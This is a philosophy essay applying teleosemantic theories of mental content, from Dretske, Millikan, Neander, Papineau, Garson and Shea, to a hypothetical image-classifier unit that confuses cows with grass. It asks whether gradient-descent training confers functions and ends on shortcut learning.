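Dretske's strict definition of indication also implies that the cow unit never indicated cows, even in the mixed set, so it is hard to see how it could have acquired the function of indicating them. Dretske could reply that certainty is needed only under suitable background conditions, which he called channel conditions, but he would then have to explain why these exclude empty meadows. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. Other teleosemantic theories avoid the problem with Dretske's definition by not requiring certainty.

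### The frog and the pellet

Certain frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. In a pond, these are often flies, which the frog eats, but in a laboratory they may be pellets. Philosophers disagree about what the inner state that triggers the tongue represents, and so about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Ruth Millikan distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, the part of the system that uses the representation to do its own job. In the frog, the visual system is the producer, and the mechanism that turns the head and fires the tongue is the consumer. Theories differ in which of the two they emphasise.

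Karen Neander's theory concentrates on the producer. Her starting point is the idea that a sensory system has the function of responding to certain causes by going into certain states. In simplified form, a sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer cause, if:

1. Selection favoured the system because it produced R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured producing R in response to nearer causes, that was because doing so was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

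The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, which makes no difference to the light reaching the eye. So the state represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly. Errors are still possible, because a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

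Millikan's theory gives more weight to the consumer, which in the frog is the tongue mechanism. On this view, the frog's state represents whatever had to be the case on past occasions when the consumer did its job in the way that explains why frogs still have it. The tongue mechanism helped frogs survive by getting them food, and it did so only when the state occurred in the presence of food. The state therefore represents frog food, and the frog misrepresents the pellet. This also deals with the distality problem, since neither a retinal image nor the light from a fly can feed a frog. The same reasoning applies to Dretske's bacteria. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, her account implies that the magnetosomes direct them away from oxygen, not towards north.

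David Papineau's theory is also based on the consumer. If a consumer responds to R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition that ensures that B leads to E. Papineau applies this to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The eagle call makes other monkeys look up, which is useful when there is an eagle. Even if passing clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls, as Papineau imagines, the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up has benefited monkeys only when there was an eagle. A state can therefore represent something that rarely causes it, which no theory based on the strongest correlation allows.

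Papineau thinks the frog's tongue mechanism has the function of catching flying insects, so the state represents flying insects. The table shows the results of applying the three theories to five possible triggers of the state.

| The state's trigger | Neander: "small, dark, moving thing" | Papineau: "flying insect" | Millikan: "frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | True | True | True |
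| A pellet | True | False | False |
| A flying insect with no food value | True | True | False |
| A crumb of meat, flicked past the frog | True | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand | False | False | False |

### Properties that selection cannot separate

All three theories allow for error, but they disagree about when it occurs. In 1990, Fodor argued that this disagreement reveals a flaw in the whole approach. Suppose that, where frogs evolved, flies were the only small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the frog's detector as having either function, and the history of selection gives us no reason to prefer one description. If the state's content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it in terms of anything more basic.

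This is a new form of the disjunction problem, called *functional indeterminacy*, in which a selection history fails to single out one content among several that occurred together. Too many descriptions fit the causes that mattered for selection, whereas the earlier difficulty was that too many things cause a state.

Papineau's first answer is that no frog ever benefited from catching a speck of dirt. That is true of real ponds, but it doesn't answer Fodor's argument, which assumes that there were no such specks. A better answer is that two properties can play different parts in an explanation even if they always occur together. Being dark helped the fly trigger the frog's tongue, and being nutritious helped it feed the frog.

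But both parts belong to the explanation. Neander made this point with an imagined population of antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin. It increased their uptake of oxygen, so they could live on higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Each of these effects helps to explain why the new haemoglobin spread, so each could count as its function. Similarly, frogs kept their detectors because responding to small dark things led them to catch those things, which nourished them. This indeterminacy would remain even if many small dark things had not been food, although that would answer Fodor's version of the problem.

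Candidate contents can differ in more than one way, and an argument that rules out one sort of candidate may leave the others untouched. They can differ in distance, which is the distality problem, and which Artiga calls horizontal indeterminacy in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. They can also be different properties of the same object at the same distance, which Artiga calls vertical indeterminacy. For example, the same object can be small, dark, nutritious and a fly.

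Finally, candidate contents can differ in how specific they are. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, nor would a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it. If content includes everything needed for success, the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Neander applied the same reasoning to the male hoverfly, which chases females. A chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. On this reading, a male that chases a female shortly before a bat eats her has misrepresented her.

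The flies that frogs ate in the past fit the description "fly or pellet" as well as "fly" and, as Artiga notes, they fit "fly or flying pig" too. He agrees with Kim Sterelny that distinguishing natural properties from artificial combinations like these is a general problem in philosophy, not one that theories of content have to solve. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) describes a more elaborate pattern that also fits all past successes. On this pattern, frogs succeed by catching insects before a certain date and pellets after it, when a kind researcher feeds any frog that catches a pellet. Bergman thinks that defenders of teleosemantics can assume a distinction between natural and artificial resemblance. That seems fair, but their answer to the disjunction problem depends on this assumption. If a network's training data contained no horses, "cow or horse on a dark night"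 fits its history as well as "cow" does, and only some such distinction excludes it.

### What the replies cost

Neander replies that selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. No frog's visual system ever responded to nutritional value, or to whether something belonged to the biological order of flies. This excludes both properties, even if they were present every time. The same reasoning excludes the crow and the infection.

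Her theory implies that a healthy frog is right about every pellet. She argues that a frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so it would be strange to say it has made an error. People do make mistakes when nothing in them has malfunctioned, but she attributes these to learning and inference. Papineau rejects her assumption that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a part of a healthy animal fail in its function. The fertilisation example supports him, since most sperm fail without being defective. Critics have also attacked the second condition of her theory, which is meant to exclude light and retinal images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Price and Artiga doubt it is consistent with the rest of her account, and that Schulte thinks it gives the wrong results in some cases. Even if the theory works, it covers only sensory states. Thoughts about the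 future must get their content in another way, because future events cannot cause present thoughts.

Millikan's theory easily excludes the retinal image, but it has trouble with specificity. Oxygen and gravity can be excluded because they are present whether or not the frog's state occurs, but crows and infections can't be excluded on that basis. Millikan answers that the visual system would need to be sensitive to signs that the food was uninfected and that no crow was near, and that there are no such signs. Manolo Martínez disputes this. The answer also makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect, which brings Millikan's theory somewhat closer to Neander's.

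Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is an objection to any theory that relies on the consumer. The kimu are simple colour-blind creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red things and makes them approach. They climb hills at dawn to look at the red sky, the snorf don't catch them, and the mutation spreads. Since the state helped only by keeping kimu away from snorf, Millikan's theory implies that it represents a place without snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red.

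Papineau replies that Pietroski's readers imagine creatures with general-purpose vision, which could use information about colour for many things. The state might well represent red in such creatures, but he finds "snorf-free" a natural description in a creature whose state only triggers a move away from danger. On this view, what a state represents depends on how many uses the rest of the system has for it.

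Papineau's own solution to the specificity problem relies on what he calls specific functions. A heart's specific function is pumping, because that is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. Hearts also circulate oxygen, but if oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may lie with the lungs. Similarly, the frog's tongue mechanism has done its job once it catches an insect, even if the frog then cannot swallow or digest it. Papineau once believed that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate, because the state could equally belong to a larger system for swallowing or digesting prey. He later decided that it belongs only to the prey-catching system, because we can explain how the larger systems work without mentioning the state until we break the prey-catching system down into its parts.

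Bergman objects that this still allows more specific contents. No other part of the frog checks insects for poison, so the mechanism's job might be to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects. The solution also assumes that the system divides into parts with separate jobs. Hearts and lungs have separate jobs, but training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce a single loss, so it may be unclear where one part's job ends and the next begins.

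Artiga starts from Millikan's theory and adds a condition to choose among properties of the same object. Of all the properties needed to explain the consumer's past successes, the state represents the one that best explains why the others occur together. His main example is a group of nerve cells that direct a dragonfly towards its prey. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the relevant properties would include being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and being able to fly. The state would represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains the other three properties, while being small explains none of the others.

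Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. None of these kinds explains the presence of the others, so Artiga accepts that the state represents "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on. He considers this only slightly disjunctive and says "bug" would be a fair approximation. Still, the content is a disjunction, although the theory was designed to remove indeterminacy. The theory also requires a fact about which explanation is best that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Artiga believes there is one and suggests counting how many of the other properties each property explains, but the count may depend on how finely one divides the properties.

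Bergman accepts the indeterminacy. He argues that philosophers disagree about the frog because there is no single right answer. Several conditions had to hold for ancestral frogs to succeed, and each sets a standard that the present state may or may not meet. Theories that favour different standards describe different but equally real features of the state, so one can say that it has several contents at once. The possible contents are still limited, because nobody thinks that the state represents distant helicopters.

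This view makes error a matter of degree. A frog that snaps at a pellet partly resembles its successful ancestors, because a moving speck is present but food is not. Bergman admits that most philosophers regard truth as all-or-nothing, and he suggests that correct representation may not be the same as truth. In 2021 he defended indeterminacy by comparing it to the vagueness of words like "bald", which people use without difficulty. By 2024 he had concluded that the two are probably different phenomena, which weakens the comparison.

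He also has to explain why human beliefs are not indeterminate in the same way. He answers that beliefs have many possible causes and uses. No single trigger or action can fix the content of a belief that it will rain, but whatever someone does with the belief, it normally helps if it rains. The frog's state, by contrast, connects one kind of input to one kind of action. A unit that serves only to push a classifier's output towards "cow" is much more like the frog's state than like a belief.

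### Cow or grass

We have a record of the cow unit's successes and failures. If training gives units functions, agreement with the labels takes the place of food. A *success* is a picture labelled 1 on which the unit fires and pushes the output towards "cow". By this standard, all the unit's firings are successes except those at empty meadows in the mixed set, which are failures.

| Candidate content | Firings with the candidate present | Successes among these | Successes with the candidate absent |
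|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 490 | 490 | 0 |
| Grass | 495 | 475 | 15 |
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 | 15 |
| Cow or grass | 510 | 490 | 0 |

"Cow" is the only candidate that was present in every success and in no failure, though it came first on none of the statistical measures. The difference comes from the 50 pictures that show a cow without grass or grass without a cow. They are too few to affect a correlation much, but they are enough to show which condition training rewarded. "Cow" would still match the successes exactly if the proportions of the pictures were different, for example if more of them showed cows off grass.

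On a selection account, that is a reason to hold that the unit represents cows and that its 20 firings at empty meadows are errors, just as eagle calls at clouds are. The reason would be weaker if the 50 pictures had hardly affected the weights, because the penalty would then explain little about why the unit is as it is.

The verdict is less clear on Neander's theory. The unit fires more reliably at cows on grass than at cows off it, so sensitivity to grass probably contributed to many of its successes, and training may have favoured responding to grass as well. Her second condition suggests a way to rank the two responses: training favoured the response to grass because grass usually came with a cow, and not the reverse. But she wrote that condition for nearer causes, such as the light from a cow, and grass is not a link in the causal chain between the cow and the unit, so her theory needs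 an extension to cover this case. Even then, the content would be something like "cow-shaped thing with a cow's hide", because the unit responds to visible features, and firing at a photograph of a realistic plastic cow would not be an error.

On the theories of Millikan and Papineau, the content is whatever condition made the output agree with the label. That condition could be "cow" or "picture that a labeller would mark 1", much as the frog's state could represent a fly or food. The two conditions agree on all 50 pictures, so the mixed set solves the problem of cows and grass but leaves the content partly indeterminate.

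The four rows of the table would be identical for the confounded set, so each theory needs a further basis for choosing between cows and grass.

Neander would also consider which features the unit was sensitive to during training. If it responded to the outlines of animals and not to the texture of the ground, training cannot have favoured it for responding to grass, even though grass was always there. If it responded only to the texture, it represents grass and is accurate when it fires at an empty meadow, even though the network's output "cow" is wrong by the labellers' standard. If the unit responded to both, the theory may not settle what it represents, because it need not have responded to one by responding to the other.

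Millikan could also explain why the labels were 1. The labellers wrote 1 because they saw a cow, and they would also have written 1 for a cow on a beach. The cow, unlike the grass, therefore helps to explain why the output agreed with the label. By this reasoning, even a unit that responds only to grass represents cows, just as the kimu's response to red represents the absence of snorf. The drawback is that the content depends on what the labellers were doing. If they had been labelling grass, the unit would have represented grass, even though the files and the final weights could have been exactly the same.

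Papineau would need to identify the specific function of whatever uses the unit's activation. If that function is only to make the output agree with the labels, he faces the same choice as Millikan about how far back to trace the explanation. Further selection could settle the matter. Engineers might train several such networks, test them on a farm with both empty meadows and cows in sheds, and keep the one that counted the cattle correctly. Cows and grass would then play different roles in explaining why the engineers kept that network, but only because the engineers had supplied the kind of evidence that the confounded set lacks.

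On Artiga's theory, the content is the property that best explains the others that occurred with it. A cow explains the outline, the hide and, if it belongs on the list, the label. Grass explains the colour and texture of the ground. Neither explains the other very well, since the cow is there partly because of the grass, but most grass has no cow on it. Counting these five features favours "cow" by three to two, but dividing the texture of the ground into blades, seed heads and shadows favours "grass" by four to three. If neither property gives a better explanation, the theory includes both in the content.

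Bergman would add nothing and could say that the unit has both contents, so it is correct in one respect and incorrect in another when it fires at an empty meadow.

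## Does training give a network's states functions?

The cow unit's firings at empty meadows count as errors only if the unit has a function, which has so far been assumed. Networks did not evolve by natural selection, but supporters of teleosemantics don't usually treat evolution as the only source of functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they appeal to natural selection or some similar process, which doesn't settle how similar the process must be. According to Umeå University's abstract for the talk *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Shea, Buckner and Piccinini have applied teleosemantic theories to artificial networks with some success, although the theories were not developed for them.

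Learning is the obvious candidate for such a process, since it often changes an animal because of the results of what the animal did.

### Recruiting an indicator

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske described how learning could give a state the function of indicating something. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce his proposal with the example of a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This is the *triggering cause* of the door's opening. The *structuring cause* explains why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend wired it that way to let the dog out in warm weather.

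Dretske's main example is a rat that gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. A perceptual state in the rat, C, indicates the light from the start but doesn't at first cause pressing. The rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, food arrives, and after enough repetitions C causes pressing. On Dretske's account, learning recruited C as a cause of pressing *because* C indicated the light. C thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, without needing anyone to assign it that function as an engineer did for the thermostat's strip. From then on, C represents that the light is on.

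Both kinds of cause are easy to find in a network. A picture's pixels trigger the output "cow", and training explains why a certain unit pushes the output towards "cow". Recruitment is harder to find. The rat's state already indicated the light before learning connected it to pressing, but training usually changes a unit's incoming and outgoing weights at the same time, so there may be no finished indicator to recruit. Dretske's account fits best when engineers keep the earlier layers fixed and train only the last one.

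Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, doubts that the account gives even the rat's state a definite content. Suppose one switch turns on the light and also connects the bar to the food dispenser. C then indicates that the light is on, that the dispenser is connected, and that pressing the bar will produce food. C also indicates that the city's power grid is working, but Stich is confident that indicating this is not its function. He sees no way to decide, however, whether its function is to indicate that the light is on or that pressing the bar will produce food.

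He also argues that what a state indicates can be indeterminate even before functions are considered. In his example, birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't taste foul. Where there are no viceroys, a bird's inner state indicates monarchs. Where viceroys are common, it indicates monarchs or viceroys. If viceroys gradually become rarer from one end of a region to the other, there seems to be no principled place to draw the line between the two cases.

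Godfrey-Smith thought that Dretske had failed to combine correlation with function, and he emphasized consequences. In a passage that Garson (2012) quotes in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, Godfrey-Smith argues that learned characteristics can have functions whenever a cognitive system maintains them because of their consequences. This seems to be an improvement. If pressing the bar takes the rat almost no effort, it may be worth pressing at every flicker, even if most flickers are false alarms. Learning would then strengthen the link between flickers and pressing, even though flickers indicate food poorly.

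### Selection without offspring

However, something can persist because of an effect that is not its function. Garson repeats Christopher Boorse's well-known counterexample of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. Every scientist who tries to repair the leak passes out, so it persists, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Millikan and Neander avoided such cases by requiring selection, which means that the trait did better than some alternative because of its effect. The leak doesn't meet this requirement because it had no alternative to compete with.

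Selection in the usual sense works on things that reproduce, and synapses, the connections between nerve cells, do not. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that things can have functions without reproducing. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more than its rivals in a population, *or to last longer than they did*. The reasons for accepting the traditional theory were that it explains why a trait exists, allows for malfunction and distinguishes functions from lucky accidents. Garson argues that his theory does all this without arbitrarily restricting functions to things that reproduce.

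Experiments on kittens illustrate how synapses can compete. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months. Most cells in the visual cortex then responded only to the other eye, whereas about 80% normally respond to both. Kittens raised in complete darkness kept roughly the normal pattern, so disuse alone does not explain the loss. The activity of the open eye seems to have driven out the connections from the covered one.

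Garson contrasts this with *neural construction*, in which the brain builds or strengthens connections where it uses them. A standard example is Donald Hebb's rule that when one cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. No other connection has to weaken, so Garson does not count this as selection among synapses.

Garson's critics replied that his theory gives functions to rocks, since hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard. Garson answered that these rocks are not a population, because none of them affects how long the others last. But rocks in a tumbler do wear each other down. Garson later added that the members of a population must affect each other's prospects by using a common resource. Rocks in a tumbler don't compete for anything, whereas synapses may compete for a chemical that keeps them alive.

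On Millikan's account, a new structure can have a function without any selection among such structures. Suppose a chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has ever sat on, and its skin produces a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The mechanism in the skin was selected for hiding the animal by producing patterns that suit the background, so the new pattern has the *derived function* of hiding the animal. Brandon Conley thinks that synapses have functions only in this derived sense. Garson accepts that derived functions exist, but he thinks it is often unclear which mechanism a structure derives its function from. For example, part of the brain specialises in recognising written words. The mechanism that produced it might be for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations of any kind.

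### One step of training

A single unit with two inputs is enough to compare training with these accounts. One input, *c*, is 1 if a picture contains a cow and 0 if it doesn't. The other, *g*, is 1 or 0 for grass. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that earlier layers supply both inputs without error and that only this unit is still learning. Its output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c × c + w_g × g + b))

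where w_c and w_g are the weights and b is an adjustable constant. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of the label "cow". With the usual loss function for such a unit, the rate at which the loss changes with a weight is the average, over all pictures, of (p − label) × input. The weights and b start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every picture. The step size, also called the learning rate, is 1.

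| Pictures in the mixed set | Number | p − label | Change to cow weight | Change to grass weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | −0.5 | +0.2375 | +0.2375 |
| Cow off grass | 25 | −0.5 | +0.0125 | 0 |
| Grass without cow | 25 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.0125 |
| Neither | 475 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | **+0.25** | **+0.225** |

After one step the cow weight is 0.25, the grass weight is 0.225, and b is still zero because the changes to it cancel out. The difference between the weights comes entirely from the 50 pictures that show a cow without grass or grass without a cow. A second step takes the weights to about 0.443 and 0.393, which doubles the gap. If training continues long enough, the cow weight keeps growing and the grass weight becomes small relative to it.

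On the confounded set, 500 pictures show a cow on grass and the rest show neither, so both weights are 0.25 after the first step. The two inputs equal each other in every picture, so every later step changes both weights by the same amount and they stay equal.

This unit meets Dretske's requirement that an indicator exist before its connection to the output. On the mixed set, however, the first step recruits both indicators. The grass input signals grass without fail, but its weight went up because grass usually came with a cow. Stich's question about the rat also applies to this input. If its function is to indicate grass, it is never wrong, but if its function is to indicate cows, because cows made the connection useful, it is wrong whenever it responds to a meadow without cows.

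Stich's butterflies also have a counterpart. Suppose the training set contains *n* cows off grass, *n* empty meadows and 500 − *n* cows on grass. After the first step the grass weight is 0.25 − *n*/1000, so it falls smoothly as exceptions become more common, and no value of *n* is an obvious cutoff. With unlimited training there is a cutoff at zero, because the weights stay equal if there are no exceptions, but even one of each kind eventually makes the cow weight dominate. The cutoff is therefore clearer for a network than for the birds, though real training always stops at some point.

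### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

The procedure in the example is *gradient descent*, the standard way of training networks. One can easily argue that it isn't selection. The unit has only one set of weights at any moment, so there is no population of rival variants from which some are eliminated. Nor does training keep what works. The values 0.25 and 0.225 were an improvement on zero, but the very next step overwrote them.

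Another, less obvious difference is that a selected-effects function is something earlier items *did*, while the grass weight went up because of a calculation of what a slightly higher weight *would* do. Before the first step the weight was zero, so the grass input had no effect on the output.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) regard training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. They note one major difference, that mutations are random while training moves the weights towards lower loss. They consider this irrelevant because both processes optimise something and so provide a goal, along with normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

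They seem right that selection does not require random variation. If a breeder could choose which mutations occurred and then bred only from the best animals, that would still be selection. They also write that configurations that reduce error are more likely to be retained, but gradient descent replaces every configuration it produces until training stops. Their appeal to optimisation would also give functions to too many things. A ball rolling into a valley moves in the direction that lowers it, but being low is not its function.

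A better argument is that training does what selection would have done. Imagine thousands of copies of the two-input unit, with weights that vary slightly and at random around zero. Each copy leaves offspring in proportion to e^(−s × loss), where s is the strength of selection. If v is the variance of the weights, then in the next generation

change in average weight ≈ −(v × s) × rate of change of the loss with that weight

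This is the rule for gradient descent, with v × s as the step size. On the mixed set, the average cow weight and the average grass weight rise in the ratio 0.25 to 0.225. This result holds only if the two weights vary independently and by the same small amount, selection is weak, the population is large enough for chance to average out, and new mutations have no overall direction.

The calculation makes the absence of rivals seem less important, because gradient descent accounts for the differences that rivals would have made. But two processes can have the same average result without both being selection. An engineer might calculate the best shape for a wing and build it once, and it might match a wing that evolved. Her wing has a function too, but that function comes from her design.

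Defenders can also answer the point about the grass weight, which applies only to the first step. After that, the weight does have effects. It raises the output for an empty meadow, whose label is 0, from 0.5 to 0.556, and the resulting error keeps the weight lower on the next step than it would otherwise be. A weight that consistently made the output worse would shrink. The final weights therefore depend partly on the effects of earlier weights, although this alone doesn't distinguish them from the leaking hose.

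Competition might distinguish them. Garson complains that earlier writers failed to separate two claims: that learning reinforces a connection because of its effects, and that learning reinforces it *over some other connection* because of its effects. Only the second implies selection. On the mixed set, training increases the cow weight more than the grass weight because their effects differ. The two weights also share something like a limited resource, since each weight's growth leaves less error for the other to correct. On the second step the cow weight grows by 0.193, but it would have grown by 0.219 without the grass input.

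Garson's examples suggest that gradient descent lies between selection and construction. In Hebb's model, activity strengthens a connection whether or not the result is good. In J. Z. Young's model of learning in octopuses and their relatives, a successful action produces a signal that strengthens the synapse that produced it and weakens the synapses that produce contrary actions. Garson treats Young's model as selectionist. Gradient descent resembles Young's model more than Hebb's, because an error signal raises or lowers weights according to their effects.

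But Garson defines success as lasting longer, and the grass weight, though smaller, lasts just as long as the cow weight. Taken literally, then, his theory implies that ordinary gradient descent does not give the connections functions. This could change if engineers later *prune* the network by removing the connections with the smallest weights, because some connections would then survive at the expense of others. Still, it would be odd if pruning gave a surviving connection a function without changing the connection itself. This may be a reason to think that the theory is wrong about which network connections have functions. Garson offers it only as a theory of biological functions and does not claim that it extends to networks.

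For the confounded set, the dispute makes no difference to the choice between cows and grass, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. In the imagined population, a copy with weights of 0.4 and 0.1 would do exactly as well as one with 0.1 and 0.4, so even undisputed selection could not favour an input for cows over an input for grass.

### Weights, units, circuits and models

Whether training involves selection also depends on what we count as competitors. A single weight has no competitors, because the programmers fixed the number of connections and training only sets their strengths.

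Units are better candidates for selection. Selectionist accounts of the brain usually begin with a random surplus of synapses, and a network's layer similarly begins with many units whose random weights make them respond to different things. A unit that responds slightly more to cows may get a large outgoing weight, while a useless one ends up with little influence. But training also changes the incoming weights. A unit that gains a large outgoing weight may therefore respond to something quite different by the end of training, and its early advantage may explain little about what it does now.

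A *circuit*, a group of units that work together, might also be selected. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among groups of neurons, although he allows that it is possible. Artificial networks raise a further problem, because researchers often decide where a circuit ends. Garson wants populations to depend on real causal interactions and not on an investigator's choice of boundaries, because a function that depended on the investigator's interests could not help explain representation. Circuits would have to meet the same condition.

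Whole models do undergo selection. Engineers can train several networks from different starting weights, keep the best one and delete the others. If they then copy its file to many machines, there is also reproduction. The kept model has the function of doing whatever made it the best. It is less clear what function, if any, this gives one of its units. Hearts have a function because ancestral animals had hearts that differed, and the differences affected survival. A rejected network may have had no unit that corresponds to the cow unit. We can still say the cow unit helped its network succeed and is there now partly for that reason, but this gives it a rather general function.

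Selection at different levels can also produce conflicting functions. Training on the confounded set might favour a unit because it responds to grass, and engineers might then keep the network because it counts cows correctly in a test. Garson is willing to accept such conflicts. He suggests that the brain's reward system could have the evolved function of pursuing food and, in an addict, an acquired function of pursuing cocaine.

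Millikan's derived functions avoid the question of whether states have rivals inside the network. Programmers copy training procedures from one project to the next because those procedures produce networks with a low loss. A training procedure can therefore have a function, and the weights it produces can derive their function from it, as a chameleon's new pattern derives its function from the skin. Garson's question about which mechanism is responsible is easier to answer here than in the brain, because the engineers have the program. But the weights' derived function is only to match the particular labels they were trained on, as the pattern's function is to match the particular background the chameleon is on, and in the confounded set those labels match both cows and grass.

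### Stabilised by success

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is probably the closest fit to gradient descent. Landau and Keren say it relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of teleosemantics. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, in Shea's theory, what counts as success depends on the factors that helped to stabilise a system's dispositions in the past. These factors may have operated over an evolutionary lineage or within the history of a single system.

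Gradient descent stabilises dispositions directly. Each picture's contribution to the change in a weight is proportional to p − label, where p is the network's output. For a cow on grass, that error shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.38 after one step on the mixed set. As the outputs approach the labels, the changes shrink towards zero. The network is left with a stable disposition to answer "cow" to such pictures because that answer agreed with the labels. This also answers the objection that training alters weights instead of keeping them, since training stops altering them when the outputs match the labels.

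The ball in the valley also comes to rest, but its final position does not depend on feedback from anything it produced. The leaking hose is harder to exclude, because its effect does keep it in place. A defender could require the system to reach the same result from many different inputs, which a trained classifier does and a leak does not. That requirement seems reasonable, but it means that stability alone is not enough to create a function.

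These functions belong in the first place to the network's behaviour. For the hidden layers between input and output, Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, had already proposed a method, which applies to simple networks trained on labelled examples:

1. Show the trained network its training examples again, and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
2. Treat the activations of a hidden layer's units as coordinates, so that each example becomes a point, and group nearby points into clusters.
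3. For each cluster, find the property that its examples share and that distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters. Consider only properties that are causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent.

The cluster represents that property. The vehicle is the cluster rather than a single unit, because the next layer treats nearby points alike. Shea attributes content to networks because doing so explains how they classify new examples correctly. The new examples fall into an old cluster because they share its property. One of his cases is NETtalk, a network trained to classify letters by their sounds. Its hidden layer had separated vowels from consonants, which was useful for the task.

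The third step excludes contents like "red or blue or green or yellow", since Shea thinks that such a mixture plays no part in causal laws. The step also applies if the 500 pictures of cows on grass in the confounded set form one cluster. If the output represents whether there is a cow, an animal's outline is relevant to that in a way that a green background is not, so the cluster probably represents some feature of cows. If the output represents grass, the cluster probably represents some feature of grass instead. The hidden layer's content therefore depends on the output's content, which Shea holds comes from the intentions of the person who built the network.

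### Functions from the people who built it

Shea accepts the consequence that such a network has no *original intentionality*, meaning that all its content comes from someone else. He also argues that other theories of content don't easily avoid depending on the modeller. A theory based on correlations in the training set relies on examples that the modeller chose. Asymmetric dependence might hold between a network's responses, but only because the modeller trained it to respond to one property and the other responses came about as a result.

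Content that a network's states get from its designers' purposes is still real content, and it allows for error, as the content of Dretske's map does. Those purposes may be enough to settle whether a network's output "cow" is a mistake. But as Garson points out, a theory of content is circular if it relies on functions that themselves depend on what people think or want.

A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests tracing the purposes further back: gradient descent optimised the model, people optimised gradient descent, and all these purposes ultimately rest on biological evolution. If teleosemantics is true of people, this removes the circle, because the designers' intentions have an explanation too. The network's content would still be borrowed from its designers, and it would be only as specific as what they had in mind. Designers seldom have anything in mind for a particular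 hidden unit, and may not know that it exists.

Garson's distinction between two roles for minds is more helpful. A mind can be one of the causes in a selection process without the resulting function depending on what anyone thinks now. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for a purpose, but nobody supposes that a dog's perception of a sheep gets its content from the shepherd. Similarly, people's judgements caused the labels in the cow case, but training used only the ones and zeros. If a pressure plate in the field had produced the same labels by writing 1 whenever a cow stood on it, the weights would have been the same, and the explanation of the network's success would still have included cows.

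The dependence on labellers that counted against Millikan's answer for the confounded set may therefore be less damaging than it looked. Her theory requires a causal link from cows to labels, which could be a person who recognises cows or a pressure plate, and she doesn't have to appeal to what the person meant. Shea thought that in a natural system evolved purposes could replace the modeller's, perhaps through the reward signals in conditioning, although he noted fierce disagreement over whether brains have anything like the rules for adjusting weights in networks.

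What a network is trained to do can also differ from what its designers intended. Suppose engineers order a cow detector, but the labellers misread their instructions and label every picture that contains grass "cow". The trained network then outputs "cow" for an empty meadow. This output is a mistake given what the engineers wanted, but a success by the standard used in training. A hidden unit that helped to produce it by responding to grass did what training had favoured it for doing.

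## When a trained network errs, is it misrepresenting or representing something else?

The network whose labellers marked all grass "cow" was wrong about the empty meadow by the engineers' standard but right by the standard of the labels. Neither standard determines whether a state inside the network misrepresented the meadow, which depends on that state's content. A mistake can therefore be relative to the designers' aim, to the *training signal* (the labels or rewards that drive changes to the weights), or to a state's content. The disjunction problem concerns the third kind of mistake, but people usually notice a failure because the network hasn't done what its designers wanted.

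### Shortcuts

A network takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Researchers call this the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes it as a network specialising in subtle features that generalise poorly beyond the training and testing data. Testing may not reveal the shortcut, because the test pictures often come from the same source as the training ones.

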